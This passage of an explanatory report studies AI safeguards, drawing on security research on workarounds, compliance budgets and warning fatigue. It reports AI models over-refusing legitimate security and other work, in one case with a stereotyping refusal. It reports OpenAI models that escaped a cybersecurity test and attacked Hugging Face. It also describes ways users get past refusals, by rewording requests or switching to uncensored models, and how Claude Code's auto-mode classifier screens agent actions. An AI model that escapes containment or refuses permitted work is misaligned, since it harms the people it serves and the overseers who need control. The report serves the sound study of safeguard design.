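If both groups make the claim equally often, the fraction is 1 and the claim doesn't change the probability that a request is hostile. Suppose instead that 20% of hostile requests and 5% of harmless ones claim authorisation in the invented example of a million requests, 100 of them hostile. The claim then appears in 20 hostile requests and 49,995 harmless ones. It raises the probability that a request is hostile about fourfold, from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,500, but more than 99.9% of the requests with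 the claim are still harmless.

A small change like this can still matter under the threshold rule for blocking. If the developer's threshold were one in 5,000, the developer should block requests that claim permission and answer otherwise identical ones that don't. But attackers would soon learn to leave the claim out, and blocking requests that include it would then stop only harmless users.

Rewarding the claim fails in a similar way. If all 100 hostile requests included it, about one in 500 requests with the claim would be hostile, twenty times the average rate. Either policy gives attackers a reason to change what they write, until the claim does little to distinguish them from honest users. Honest users are slower to adapt because they don't know there is a rule. A lawyer who states her role, as users are commonly advised to do, has no reason to suspect that this makes a refusal more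 likely.

A claim is more informative when it is hard to fake, so Campbell recommends that developers verify authorisation through the system, for example with verified accounts, instead of relying on text in a prompt. The problem may become more pressing as companies give security work to AI agents, because an agent's instructions are likely to say that it has permission to examine threats, and that statement would accompany everything it does.

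### Judging what a request would accomplish

If purposes are so hard to verify, a safeguard could ignore them. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose that developers judge a request by what an answer would technically accomplish. They found that three leading models refused a request with one introduction but complied when a different introduction preceded a request for the same actions.

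The researchers, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, worked with security experts who wrote sample requests and rated them while ignoring what the user claimed to want. Whenever two requests received the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment, the experts revised the rating scheme. The final scheme rates requests on five properties.

One of the harmless requests asks a model to review an organisation's DNS configuration, the settings that direct traffic to its website and email. The model should suggest protections against forged records and fake emails, or report the tradeoffs if it is unsure. The experts rated it as follows.

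| Property | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were hostile | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | That of a practitioner with about 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant |
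| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Quite uncommon |

A developer then chooses a policy that turns the ratings into a decision. Of the three policies that Linder and colleagues illustrate, the two that use all five properties allow the DNS request. The strictest uses only two properties and requires low offensive risk, so it refuses. A policy can still over-refuse, but the framework shows which rating caused the refusal, so the developer can decide whether the policy is too strict. The student on the blue team and the user who doesn't mention a competition would also get the same answer.

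A drawback of this consistency is that the framework ignores a stated purpose even when it is informative. Anyone can claim good intentions, but a harmless user has little reason to claim bad ones. If someone says they want to break into a former employer's network, a sensible safeguard should take that into account.

The framework also treats each request separately, so an attacker can divide a harmful project into steps that look harmless. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which requests that looked minor on their own were part of a larger attack. They recommend combining the framework with systems that monitor a user's requests over time.

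The ratings are also difficult to produce. Experts mostly agreed on how much a request would contribute to an attack, but their estimates of how often defenders make such requests depended heavily on where they had worked. The researchers rated requests by hand and have not built an automatic system, which any large service would need. Even good ratings would not distinguish a penetration tester's request for an exploit from a criminal's.

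### When the answer depends on who is asking

Users also reveal things about themselves without trying to justify a request. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused 3.61% of questions without a biography, but almost 11% when the biography described a foreign user with little education and limited English. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered such questions correctly for other users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no comparable increase. The biographies were partly caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect, and the models are now old.

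In a 2026 experiment, Yildirim found a smaller effect in newer models. Adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to the project coordinator's introduction further lowered GPT-5.2's score on harmless tasks, from 55.7% to 51.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5's, from 50.7% to 44.6%. Several models also refused more harmless tasks. The effects were modest, and some were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

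The evidence on race and dialect is harder to interpret. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open-weight models to complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen 3 never refused. Gemma 3 failed to complete about 28% of the sentences when the user said he was Black, compared with an average of about 19% when he said he was White or Singaporean. Nearly all of these failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The whole experiment produced only 38 outright refusals, and users who said they were White received the most. Some of the evasions may therefore reflect confusion about the task rather than suspicion of the user.

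Haq and Saldías also report that writing in dialect gets past the model's safeguards. But the users who wrote in dialect did not state their race or job, which could account for much of the difference. When no users gave that information, Gemma evaded about 5% of the sentences when the instructions were in African American Vernacular English and 4% when they were in standard English. Only Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, produced a clearly lower rate, less than 1%.

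*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that naming a prominent group can also trigger a refusal of a harmless request. Some groups appear more often than others in toxic test prompts, which distorts simple comparisons. After adjustment for this, the largest gaps between groups were 1.16 percentage points in Llama 3 and 2.16 in Teuken, another language model.

Differences between users could matter more as chatbots remember more about them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues raised this concern about ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries personal details from one conversation to the next. If a model reacts to a stored diagnosis as some models did to the one sentence Yildirim added, someone who mentioned their diagnosis once could get more refusals on unrelated tasks months later, without knowing why.

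## What people do when a safeguard blocks their work

A user with a legitimate task still has to finish it after a safeguard blocks the request. Security researchers have studied this in hospitals and offices for years and found that staff usually find a workaround, a way to get the job done despite the control. They rarely give up or openly defy the rules.

### Cups over the sensors

In *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues describe dozens of ways clinicians get round computer security. They interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and shadowed some of them. They also interviewed 19 security experts, IT staff and executives.

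Many of the workarounds involved logging in and out. If a doctor walks away from a computer without logging out, a colleague may order drugs for the wrong patient, so some hospitals installed sensors that ended a session when nobody was nearby. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors. At another, the most junior member of each team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboards. One physician used a dictation system that logged him out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day logging back in.

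Entire units shared one password for a medical device and taped it to the device. Staff wrote the lock codes for emergency supply rooms on the doors so that a forgotten code wouldn't keep a colleague from the supplies. One software vendor even handed out stickers for users to write their username and password on and put on the monitor.

Koppel and colleagues concluded that workarounds were the norm and that staff often taught them as correct practice. They based this judgement on many visits and conversations, and did not count how many people used each workaround.

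Some of the workarounds were dangerous. A technician used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports. One records system would not let clinicians end a session until they had ordered a blood thinner, even for a patient who was already taking it. Clinicians ordered a second dose, which could have killed the patient if given, then logged back in to cancel it.

### Employees who build their own protection

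In 118 interviews at a large multinational company, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse found that some employees who thought the official security rules were unworkable still cared about security, so they devised protective practices of their own. The researchers called this shadow security in their paper *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014). It is a third response besides following the rules or ignoring them, which security managers often assume are the only two.

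One employee, for example, was supposed to move files on an encrypted memory stick but didn't have one, so they used an ordinary stick and deleted the files afterwards. This broke the rule but was also an attempt to manage the risk. It offered less protection than the employee probably thought, because an attacker can often recover deleted files.

| What employees reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
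| They knew the information they handled was important | 118 |
| They took active steps to protect it | 108 |
| Security measures had blocked their main task | 53 |
| They had used unofficial methods in response to such a block | 43 |
| They had devised their own solutions because IT support was slow | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used | 37 |
| They or their colleagues used other people's accounts to get access quickly | 13 |
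| They felt that security concerns they raised went unnoticed | 8 |

The true numbers could be higher, because the interviewers asked about security policies and did not press anyone to admit breaking them. The employees had also volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so they may have been more interested in security than their colleagues.

### How a workaround becomes normal

Workarounds developed in much the same way in the hospitals and the company. Someone had an urgent task that a security control didn't allow for, so they found a local fix. Because the fix worked, colleagues copied it and managers tolerated it, until it became ordinary practice and the people in charge of security no longer noticed it.

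One newcomer at the company used colleagues' logins for about four months because his own access came through only when he was about to leave. Anyone reading the access records would have taken his work for theirs. Another employee said that a way of getting documents past the company's filters was "the first trick that was taught to me". Managers had little reason to stop such practices, since they valued productivity too. The three managers in the study also said they had received no security training. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints does not prove that a control is working.

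Unlike a nurse, who can't choose a different records system, someone whose chatbot refuses a request can often open another one within minutes. The developer of the first chatbot then sees even less of the workaround than a hospital does.

### Asking again in other words

The easiest response to a refusal is to reword the request. At the security company ExtraHop, a team asked AI agents to investigate an attack on a known Windows flaw, and many models refused. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that most models completed the same investigation after the team described it differently, though one major model refused every version.

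Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* ("Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI that you're not a villain"), retells interviews that the news site TechCrunch conducted with security professionals. Some complained that, even after a developer had verified them, the same request could get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days. This inconsistency gives users a reason to keep trying after a refusal.

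In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much help a user can recover after an unhelpful first reply. They started with 398 questions that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. One user, for instance, asked how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later mentioned a marketing course. For each question, the researchers made a checklist of the harmless information the user needed, with 18 items on average.

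Researchers simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. In some conversations, the user explained the harmless purpose of their question. In others, the user only objected, rephrased the question without explaining its purpose, or made neutral remarks such as "I see".

| Share of the checklist covered | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| First reply only | 10.5% | 37.6% |
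| Whole conversation, no explanation | 15.3% | 49.6% |
| Whole conversation, with an explanation | 37.0% | 75.2% |

Every model gave more of the needed information when the user explained the purpose, with gains of 17 to 37 percentage points. Conversations with and without an explanation had the same range of lengths, so the gains did not come from having more replies.

This is compatible with the evidence that claiming a legitimate role can increase refusals, because the two studies tested different situations. Kucherenko and colleagues added general statements about the user's job to requests that were already harmless. Zheng and colleagues' simulated users gave a specific innocent purpose for a question that sounded harmful, which indicated what kind of answer would be useful.

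Explanations also led to replies that another AI model rated as more harmful. It scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the highest score in each conversation was on average 0.4 to 1.3 points higher when the user explained the purpose. The experiment included only users with harmless aims, so it can't show how much an attacker would gain from a false explanation. The simulated users also kept talking after a refusal, whereas a real user might give up.

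### Giving up or accepting a weaker model

When a user gives up, the only trace may be that the conversation ends. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined samples from LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in the LMSYS sample and less than 1% in the WildChat sample. Users tended to give feedback on unsatisfactory answers rather than on refusals.

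Refusals may bother people less than bad answers do, but an analysis of feedback misses anyone who closed the window without comment. The conversations also predate the classifiers around Fable 5, and even if the average is low, the rate could be much higher for people in security or biology.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to how often users encounter refusals. It suggests that users may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence. If so, the people whose work triggers a model's safeguards most often are the most likely to stop using it.

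A security analyst who gives up on the model usually has to do the work by hand. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) of Cisco Talos describes this as a burden that falls on defenders but not on attackers. He argues that the lost time matters most during a live attack. He presents no measurements of it, but advises companies to record how often models refuse their staff's requests.

Other users accept an older or weaker model. Anthropic officially offers this as a fallback, which benefits the company because it keeps users on a service it can monitor. But the fallback doesn't always get the job done. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He complains that Claude directs him to an older model when this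 happens, and that the older model also tries to stop him.

He could have applied for verified access, but he objected to waiting several days and sending a copy of his ID. Instead, he used open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3. He says they confirmed the problem, helped him fix it and verified the fix.

An employee might also turn to a service the employer has not approved. Kirlappos and colleagues compare shadow security to "shadow IT", in which staff bypass the IT department to get the services they want. A personal chatbot account would make this easy, and the employer would lose track of any confidential data staff pasted into it. This is plausible, but none of the security professionals' accounts from 2026 describes an employee secretly switching services after a refusal.

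### Switching models during an attack

The best-documented switch took place during the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's network, and the attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff asked commercial AI models to help reconstruct the attack, but the requests included real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked them. TechTarget identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

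Hugging Face moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. It says the work took hours with AI instead of the usual days. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the company's response, but Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay in its disclosure.

The attacker turned out to be a pair of OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test, so the defenders worked under tighter restrictions than the attacker. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need one rather than count on an exception from a developer. A post-mortem of the breach that Lee co-wrote gives the same advice. Hugging Face also recommends having such a model ready, but says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

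Other security professionals give a more mixed picture. According to Antipov, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, says defenders ask for help with attacks because trying to exploit a suspected flaw is the surest way to find out whether it can be exploited in practice. The table lists what others reported.

| Who | What they reported | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of a smartphone component maker | The model stops as soon as it recognises a security task | The employer is not in a trusted access programme |
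| Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat | Restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models | Anyone can run these models without a developer's approval |
| Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, a vulnerability research company | Staff prefer local models for finding and exploiting flaws, and use commercial ones mainly for reverse engineering | Confidentiality |
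| Other researchers | Safeguards are not a serious obstacle | They use AI only for preparatory work |

These are individual accounts, and Thompson's is an opinion about what other people do. Stagno describes an actual preference for local models, but confidentiality would be a reason to use them even if commercial models never refused. An undisclosed vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, and sending it to an outside service risks a leak.

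Some security vendors are now building model switching into their products. TechTarget describes a coalition of 15 vendors, founded in July 2026, that has proposed a design that makes models easy to swap, so the software can send a task to another model if the first one declines it. This would make the workaround a standard feature, and the analyst using the product might never learn that a model had refused. The vendors have a commercial interest in presenting refusals as a serious problem, but they also have direct experience of them, since a refusal can stop their product from working.

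### What the download counts show

Displacement happens when blocked users, harmless or hostile, move to tools with weaker safeguards. The accounts from Hugging Face and the developer show that this happens, but not how often. The closest large-scale data are on "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models with their trained refusals removed.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications and cybersecurity tools 16%.

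An AI classifier labelled 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. The others could have served legitimate or harmful purposes. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so the 25% is a rough estimate. It is also a share of applications rather than users, and one popular application may have more users than hundreds of abandoned ones.

Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before a surge in the number of uncensored models and coincided with software that made the models easier to install. This timing suggests that convenience mattered more than the number of models. The counts don't show whether the developers had left a commercial service because of refusals.

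An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The total is much larger than the number of people who downloaded the models, because one person or automated system can download the same model many times. Downloads were also concentrated in the most popular models, and the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million.

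Both studies count uncensored models, so they miss moves that security professionals describe, such as Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2, an ordinary open-weight model. Bianco points out that such models have far fewer restrictions than the leading commercial ones, so attackers can also use them without removing anything. The counts therefore leave out much of the switching that safeguards may cause, and they include many people who never encountered a refusal.

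Developers have better data because they can see what users do before and after a block. For example, after Anthropic narrowed its biology block in August 2026, it could have checked whether people who had often been sent to a weaker model increased their use of Fable more than similar users who had not. A larger increase would suggest that the blocks had been driving people away.

There is even less evidence about hostile users. Bianco claims that state-sponsored attackers moved to models on their own machines after companies banned them from commercial ones. This is plausible, but Bianco gives no figures. Even if true, it would not prove that the bans were useless, because a ban may still slow attackers down and force them to use a less capable model. However, the company can no longer watch them once they leave.

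### People who leave for other reasons

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines why people choose open models, using 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. The posts date from March 2023 to January 2025.

Dislike of safety filters was one of several reasons people ran their own models. Critics called the filters paternalistic, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". People used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. Some also wanted privacy, including one who used AI in therapy and had to protect patients' information. Others were tired of commercial models changing without notice and breaking their work. One calculated that a large job cost $20 in electricity at home and would have cost $400 through the cheapest commercial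 service.

Members also had strong reasons to stay with commercial models. They complained that open models were hard to install and generally less capable, especially in languages other than English. Buying hardware could also cost more than it saved. One member estimated that a computer would have to run at its limit for six years to pay for itself compared with using OpenAI's models.

The study doesn't show which reason was most common, because the researchers selected discussions to find themes rather than surveying users. People on a forum about local models also don't represent everyone who has had a request refused. But the study does show that someone who runs an open model may have chosen it for price or privacy, and would have left a commercial service even if it had no safeguards.

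Bianco argues that commercial models used to be good enough to make their restrictions worth tolerating, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a refusal is now more likely to make users switch to an open-weight model, because they give up less by switching.

### What is lost when a legitimate user leaves

One loss is monitoring, because an AI developer can look for suspicious patterns across many requests to its own service but can't see requests to a model on someone else's computer. If an employee misuses that model, or an attacker takes over the employee's account, the developer won't see the warning signs, and the employer will notice only if it has its own monitoring.

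The developer also loses information about its mistakes. Hugging Face told the companies concerned what had happened, but a user who quietly changes models tells the developer nothing. A safeguard can even appear to improve when users leave. In a hypothetical example, a service has 1,000 users who all open the same number of sessions. Fifty are security professionals, and a classifier interrupts half of their sessions and 2% of everyone else's. Overall, it interrupts 4.4% of sessions. If 40 of the professionals leave, that rate falls to 2.5%, although the classifier is as strict as before.

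Users who switch away from a commercial model lose whatever protections it still had. Even trusted access programmes prohibit clearly malicious work such as ransomware. Someone who switches to an uncensored model to analyse one piece of malware gets one that has had its refusals removed on every other subject too. If a company puts that model into a product, all of its customers get it. An ordinary open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 may still refuse some requests, so a switch like Hugging Face's loses less protection.

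Moving to a model on one's own machines can also improve security. When Hugging Face did this, none of the attack data, or the stolen credentials referenced in it, left its systems. The overall effect on security depends on who runs the new model and how well they protect it. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA worried that restrictions on trusted download sites would push people towards files from unknown sources.

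### When a workaround does no harm

Some workarounds are harmless, and a few protect people better than the official system does. In one hospital, nurses monitored intensive care patients by camera from a distant station. Staff covered the camera when they bathed a patient, which interrupted the monitoring for a few minutes but protected the patient's privacy.

Rewording a harmless question is often just as innocent. A password taped to a medical device exposes every patient whose treatment depends on it, but a chemist who rewords a legitimate question exposes nobody by getting the answer, because the answer is harmless. The risk is that the successful wording also works for harmful questions. If the chemist shares it with colleagues, it may eventually reach someone who wants to misuse it.

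Harmless workarounds can still make attackers harder to find. Kirlappos and colleagues note that when many employees break the rules, signs of a real attack get lost among ordinary violations. An AI developer could have the same trouble finding attackers if harmless users routinely reword blocked requests.

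## How repeated warnings and checks wear out cooperation

A refusal stops a task, but most security demands only slow it down. Logging in or answering a warning takes a few seconds, and people will usually do it once. When they face these demands repeatedly, they start to skip them or click through without reading.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that each employee has a compliance budget, a limited amount of effort they will put into meeting security demands before they stop complying. Employees weighed the effort against the benefit to themselves, and also considered how complying would help or harm the company.

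Sasse later listed what uses up the compliance budget. Security demands take physical effort, such as typing a password, and mental effort, such as remembering it. They can also delay an employee's main task, make it fail, or force the employee to start again. The perceived burden of a demand matters more than its measurable burden, and the load adds up across tasks.

Suppose an employee will put up with 20 minutes of security tasks a day, and the existing rules take 19. A new two-minute check looks trivial to the department that introduces it, but it takes her past her limit. She then has to skip something, and instead of the new check she may skip whatever is easiest, such as encrypting customer files.

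Her irritation can also spread to the other rules, as in the circle of distrust that Adams and Sasse described. In the extreme case, one more small demand makes her stop following any of the rules. Seventeen interviews can't show where that limit is or how often people give up altogether.

*“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) draws on 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey of 1,256 employees. In one survey scenario, a team had to share restricted files before a deadline, but some members lacked access and getting it would take about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the files to the team's mailing list. The people who chose it knew it was risky and rated its severity at 4 out of 5. In the comments, most respondents described the harm from missing the deadline as certain and the harm from breaking the rule as only possible.

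A company can restore some of an employee's compliance budget by removing demands or making them easier. Beautement and colleagues argue that managers can also shift an employee's limit by changing how they see the burdens and benefits of complying, and that managers should use the budget where compliance matters most. It is less clear whether rest alone restores it. Experiments have found that attention to warnings partly recovers overnight, but a person who notices a warning may still be unwilling to comply with it.

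People's tolerance for security checks also depends on when the checks occur. In *Human factors* (2009), the columnist Wendy Grossman gave the example of logging in to six machines with six passwords. Doing this in the morning and again after lunch is annoying but tolerable. Being logged out after every two-minute pause in typing would make her want to smash the machines. She also pointed out that a company can manage how much security effort it demands of its employees, but nobody does this for the public. Each bank, website and app sets its own requirements without any information about what the others already require.

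### Security fatigue

Grossman called the result "security fatigue". Seven years later, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of it. They had asked 40 people about their online activities, their views on computer security, and whether they understood security icons and terms. Co-author Mary Theofanos said in NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* (2016) that "we weren't even looking for fatigue in our interviews", but that weariness appeared throughout the data.

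The researchers defined security fatigue as a weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security, and found it in more than half of the people they interviewed. One said, "I get tired of remembering my username and passwords." Another had stopped paying attention to warnings because people get weary of hearing "watch out for this or watch out for that". The researchers traced this to decision fatigue, which sets in when people face more decisions than they can manage. Tired users put decisions off, chose the easiest option, acted on impulse or ignored the rules.

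The interviewers did not ask about fatigue, so they are unlikely to have suggested the idea to participants. But they also didn't measure how many security demands each person faced, so the study can't show that people with more demands were more tired. The interviews took place in early 2011 and were already old when the study was published.

Some of the resignation had other causes. Many interviewees thought they had nothing worth stealing. Dark Reading's *Decision-making overload with passwords, certificates, software updates frustrates users* quotes one as saying that if thieves wanted the interviewee's blueberry muffin recipe, "they can go ahead". Others thought security was their bank's job, or doubted that they could protect their data when large organisations kept getting hacked. These people saw little benefit in complying, and having fewer passwords wouldn't change that.

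NIST recommended limiting the number of security decisions users have to make, making it simple to choose the right action, and designing for consistent decisions wherever possible.

### How habituation differs from fatigue

A tired user notices a warning but can't face dealing with it. Users can also stop noticing a warning without feeling tired or annoyed. Psychologists call this habituation, a decreasing response to a repeated stimulus. The brain builds a model of something it has seen and compares what it sees later with that model. If the two match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to what is actually there.

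People get used to security warnings quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply on the second exposure.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over five days (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). Attention fell during each session and partly recovered by the next day, but still declined overall.

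They then ran a three-week experiment to see whether behaviour also changed. Students installed and ranked apps on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them not to install any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card, and they had to pass a quiz on this before starting. The students saw just under five permission warnings per weekday, and more than a third listed a forbidden permission.

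At first, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, sometimes with animation, rejected 76%. Since varying the design made the decline much smaller, habituation probably explains much of it. Some students may also have concluded that the warnings didn't matter, because the apps were actually safe and nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden one.

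Designers can vary a warning's appearance and still follow NIST's advice to be consistent, as long as the safe choice stays the same. Novelty is unlikely to help with fatigue, because a person who is tired of warnings probably won't welcome an animated one.

### When people heed browser warnings

By 2013, many security experts believed that users ignored nearly all warnings. Laboratory studies seemed to confirm this, but participants often felt safe there or wanted to finish their assigned task. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured what people did during ordinary browsing, using data on 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings from users who had agreed to share it.

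The browsers warned about malware (a site that may infect the computer), phishing (a site that imitates another to steal passwords) and SSL errors (the browser can't confirm a secure connection to the right site). The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

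Users heeded most malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct. Many SSL warnings, however, were false alarms caused by badly configured websites. People may have learned which warnings to trust, although the warnings also differed in other ways.

The gap between the browsers on SSL errors is partly an artefact. The Firefox figure comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing pre-release versions. Firefox also remembered when a user had decided to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite the warning. This person would click through one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome.

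Repeated warnings may also have led Chrome's users to pay less attention. Users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about the most common type of SSL error, which made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, but 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates, which were much rarer. This is a correlation, and users might pay more attention to an expired certificate because the site worked normally the week before.

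Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people visually towards the safe choice, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. People were evidently willing to give the warning more attention than the old design drew.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

The best AI evidence on repeated checks comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Until recently, Claude Code by default asked the user for permission before every file change and command. These prompts protect the user from the agent's mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files, so they are more like browser warnings than refusals, which protect other people from the user.

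Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe, so neither figure proves that users have stopped reading. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but a programmer may reject a plan just because another approach would be better, so this is weak evidence that users can spot a dangerous command.

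Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that tested attention directly. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Either fatigue or habituation could explain the decline. But about five in six testers missed the dangerous command even early in the session, so weariness that built up during it can't be the main reason they missed it. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work. They may also have cared less because they were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

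Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told the tool to stop prompting them about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The compliance budget would predict this. Someone tired of approving harmless tests can turn off every prompt at once, including the one that would appear before a deletion.

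Anthropic responded mainly by asking less often. It introduced auto mode in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans that August. In October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

Auto mode sorts an agent's actions in stages:

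1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project.
2. A fast classifier checks everything else and is deliberately quick to object.
3. If it objects, a slower check reasons about the action and makes the final decision.
4. If the action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. The user has to step in only if Claude asks or if blocks pile up, at three in a row or 20 in a session.

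In Anthropic's first tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic staff were using. It missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though there were only 52 of these. In the later experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because agents that don't stop to ask can do more work. It acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. But the experiment suggests that few people are that careful.

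### Forty prompts a day

Removing prompts could improve safety. In an invented example, a programmer gets 40 permission prompts a day, and one of them matters. Each takes 20 seconds to read properly, and she is willing to spend 200 seconds a day on them. She can't tell in advance which one matters, so she reads ten carefully and approves the rest at a glance. If a filter removes 35 of the harmless prompts, she has time to read the remaining five properly.

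| | 40 prompts | 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Time available for each prompt | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Prompts she can read properly | 10 | 5 |
| Share of prompts that matter | 2.5% | 20% |
| Chance that she properly reads the one that matters | 25% | 100% |

She now has time to read every prompt, and more reason to, since each one is eight times as likely to matter.

Her chance of reading the important prompt is 100% only if the filter always keeps it. If there is a 10% chance that the filter removes it and lets the action go ahead, her chance of reading it falls to 90%. If the filter picked the 35 prompts to keep at random, it would keep the important one only 12.5% of the time, and she would be worse off than before. In this example, the filter has to keep the important prompt more than 25% of the time to be worth using.

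The programmer may also not spend the saved time on the remaining prompts. The students in the app experiment saw about five warnings a day and still let 45% of the forbidden apps through by the end. If the filter kept 90% of the important prompts and the programmer likewise caught only 55% of those, she would catch twice as many as before but still miss about half of the dangerous actions.

### Disclaimers, crisis messages and fallback notices

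Chatbots also repeat messages that don't ask for approval. They may add a disclaimer to a medical answer, show a helpline number when a conversation mentions suicide, or announce that a weaker model has taken over. The evidence for expecting fatigue or habituation here comes mainly from the older research on browsers and phones, which did not test such messages.

A disclaimer most resembles a passive warning, which appears on screen without interrupting the user. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people simulated phishing emails. Internet Explorer's passive warning failed to protect 90% of those who saw it, while its interrupting warning failed to protect 45%. Nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning fell for the attack. If disclaimers work the same way, advice to see a doctor that appears under every health question will do little, even for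 the few questions where it is urgent.

The label naming the model after a fallback is also passive, so a user who has seen it many times might overlook it and mistake a weaker model's answer for the stronger model's. Fallbacks can also cause fatigue, because getting the stronger model back takes extra steps, which use up some of the user's compliance budget. A more intrusive notice would be harder to miss, but it would add another interruption.

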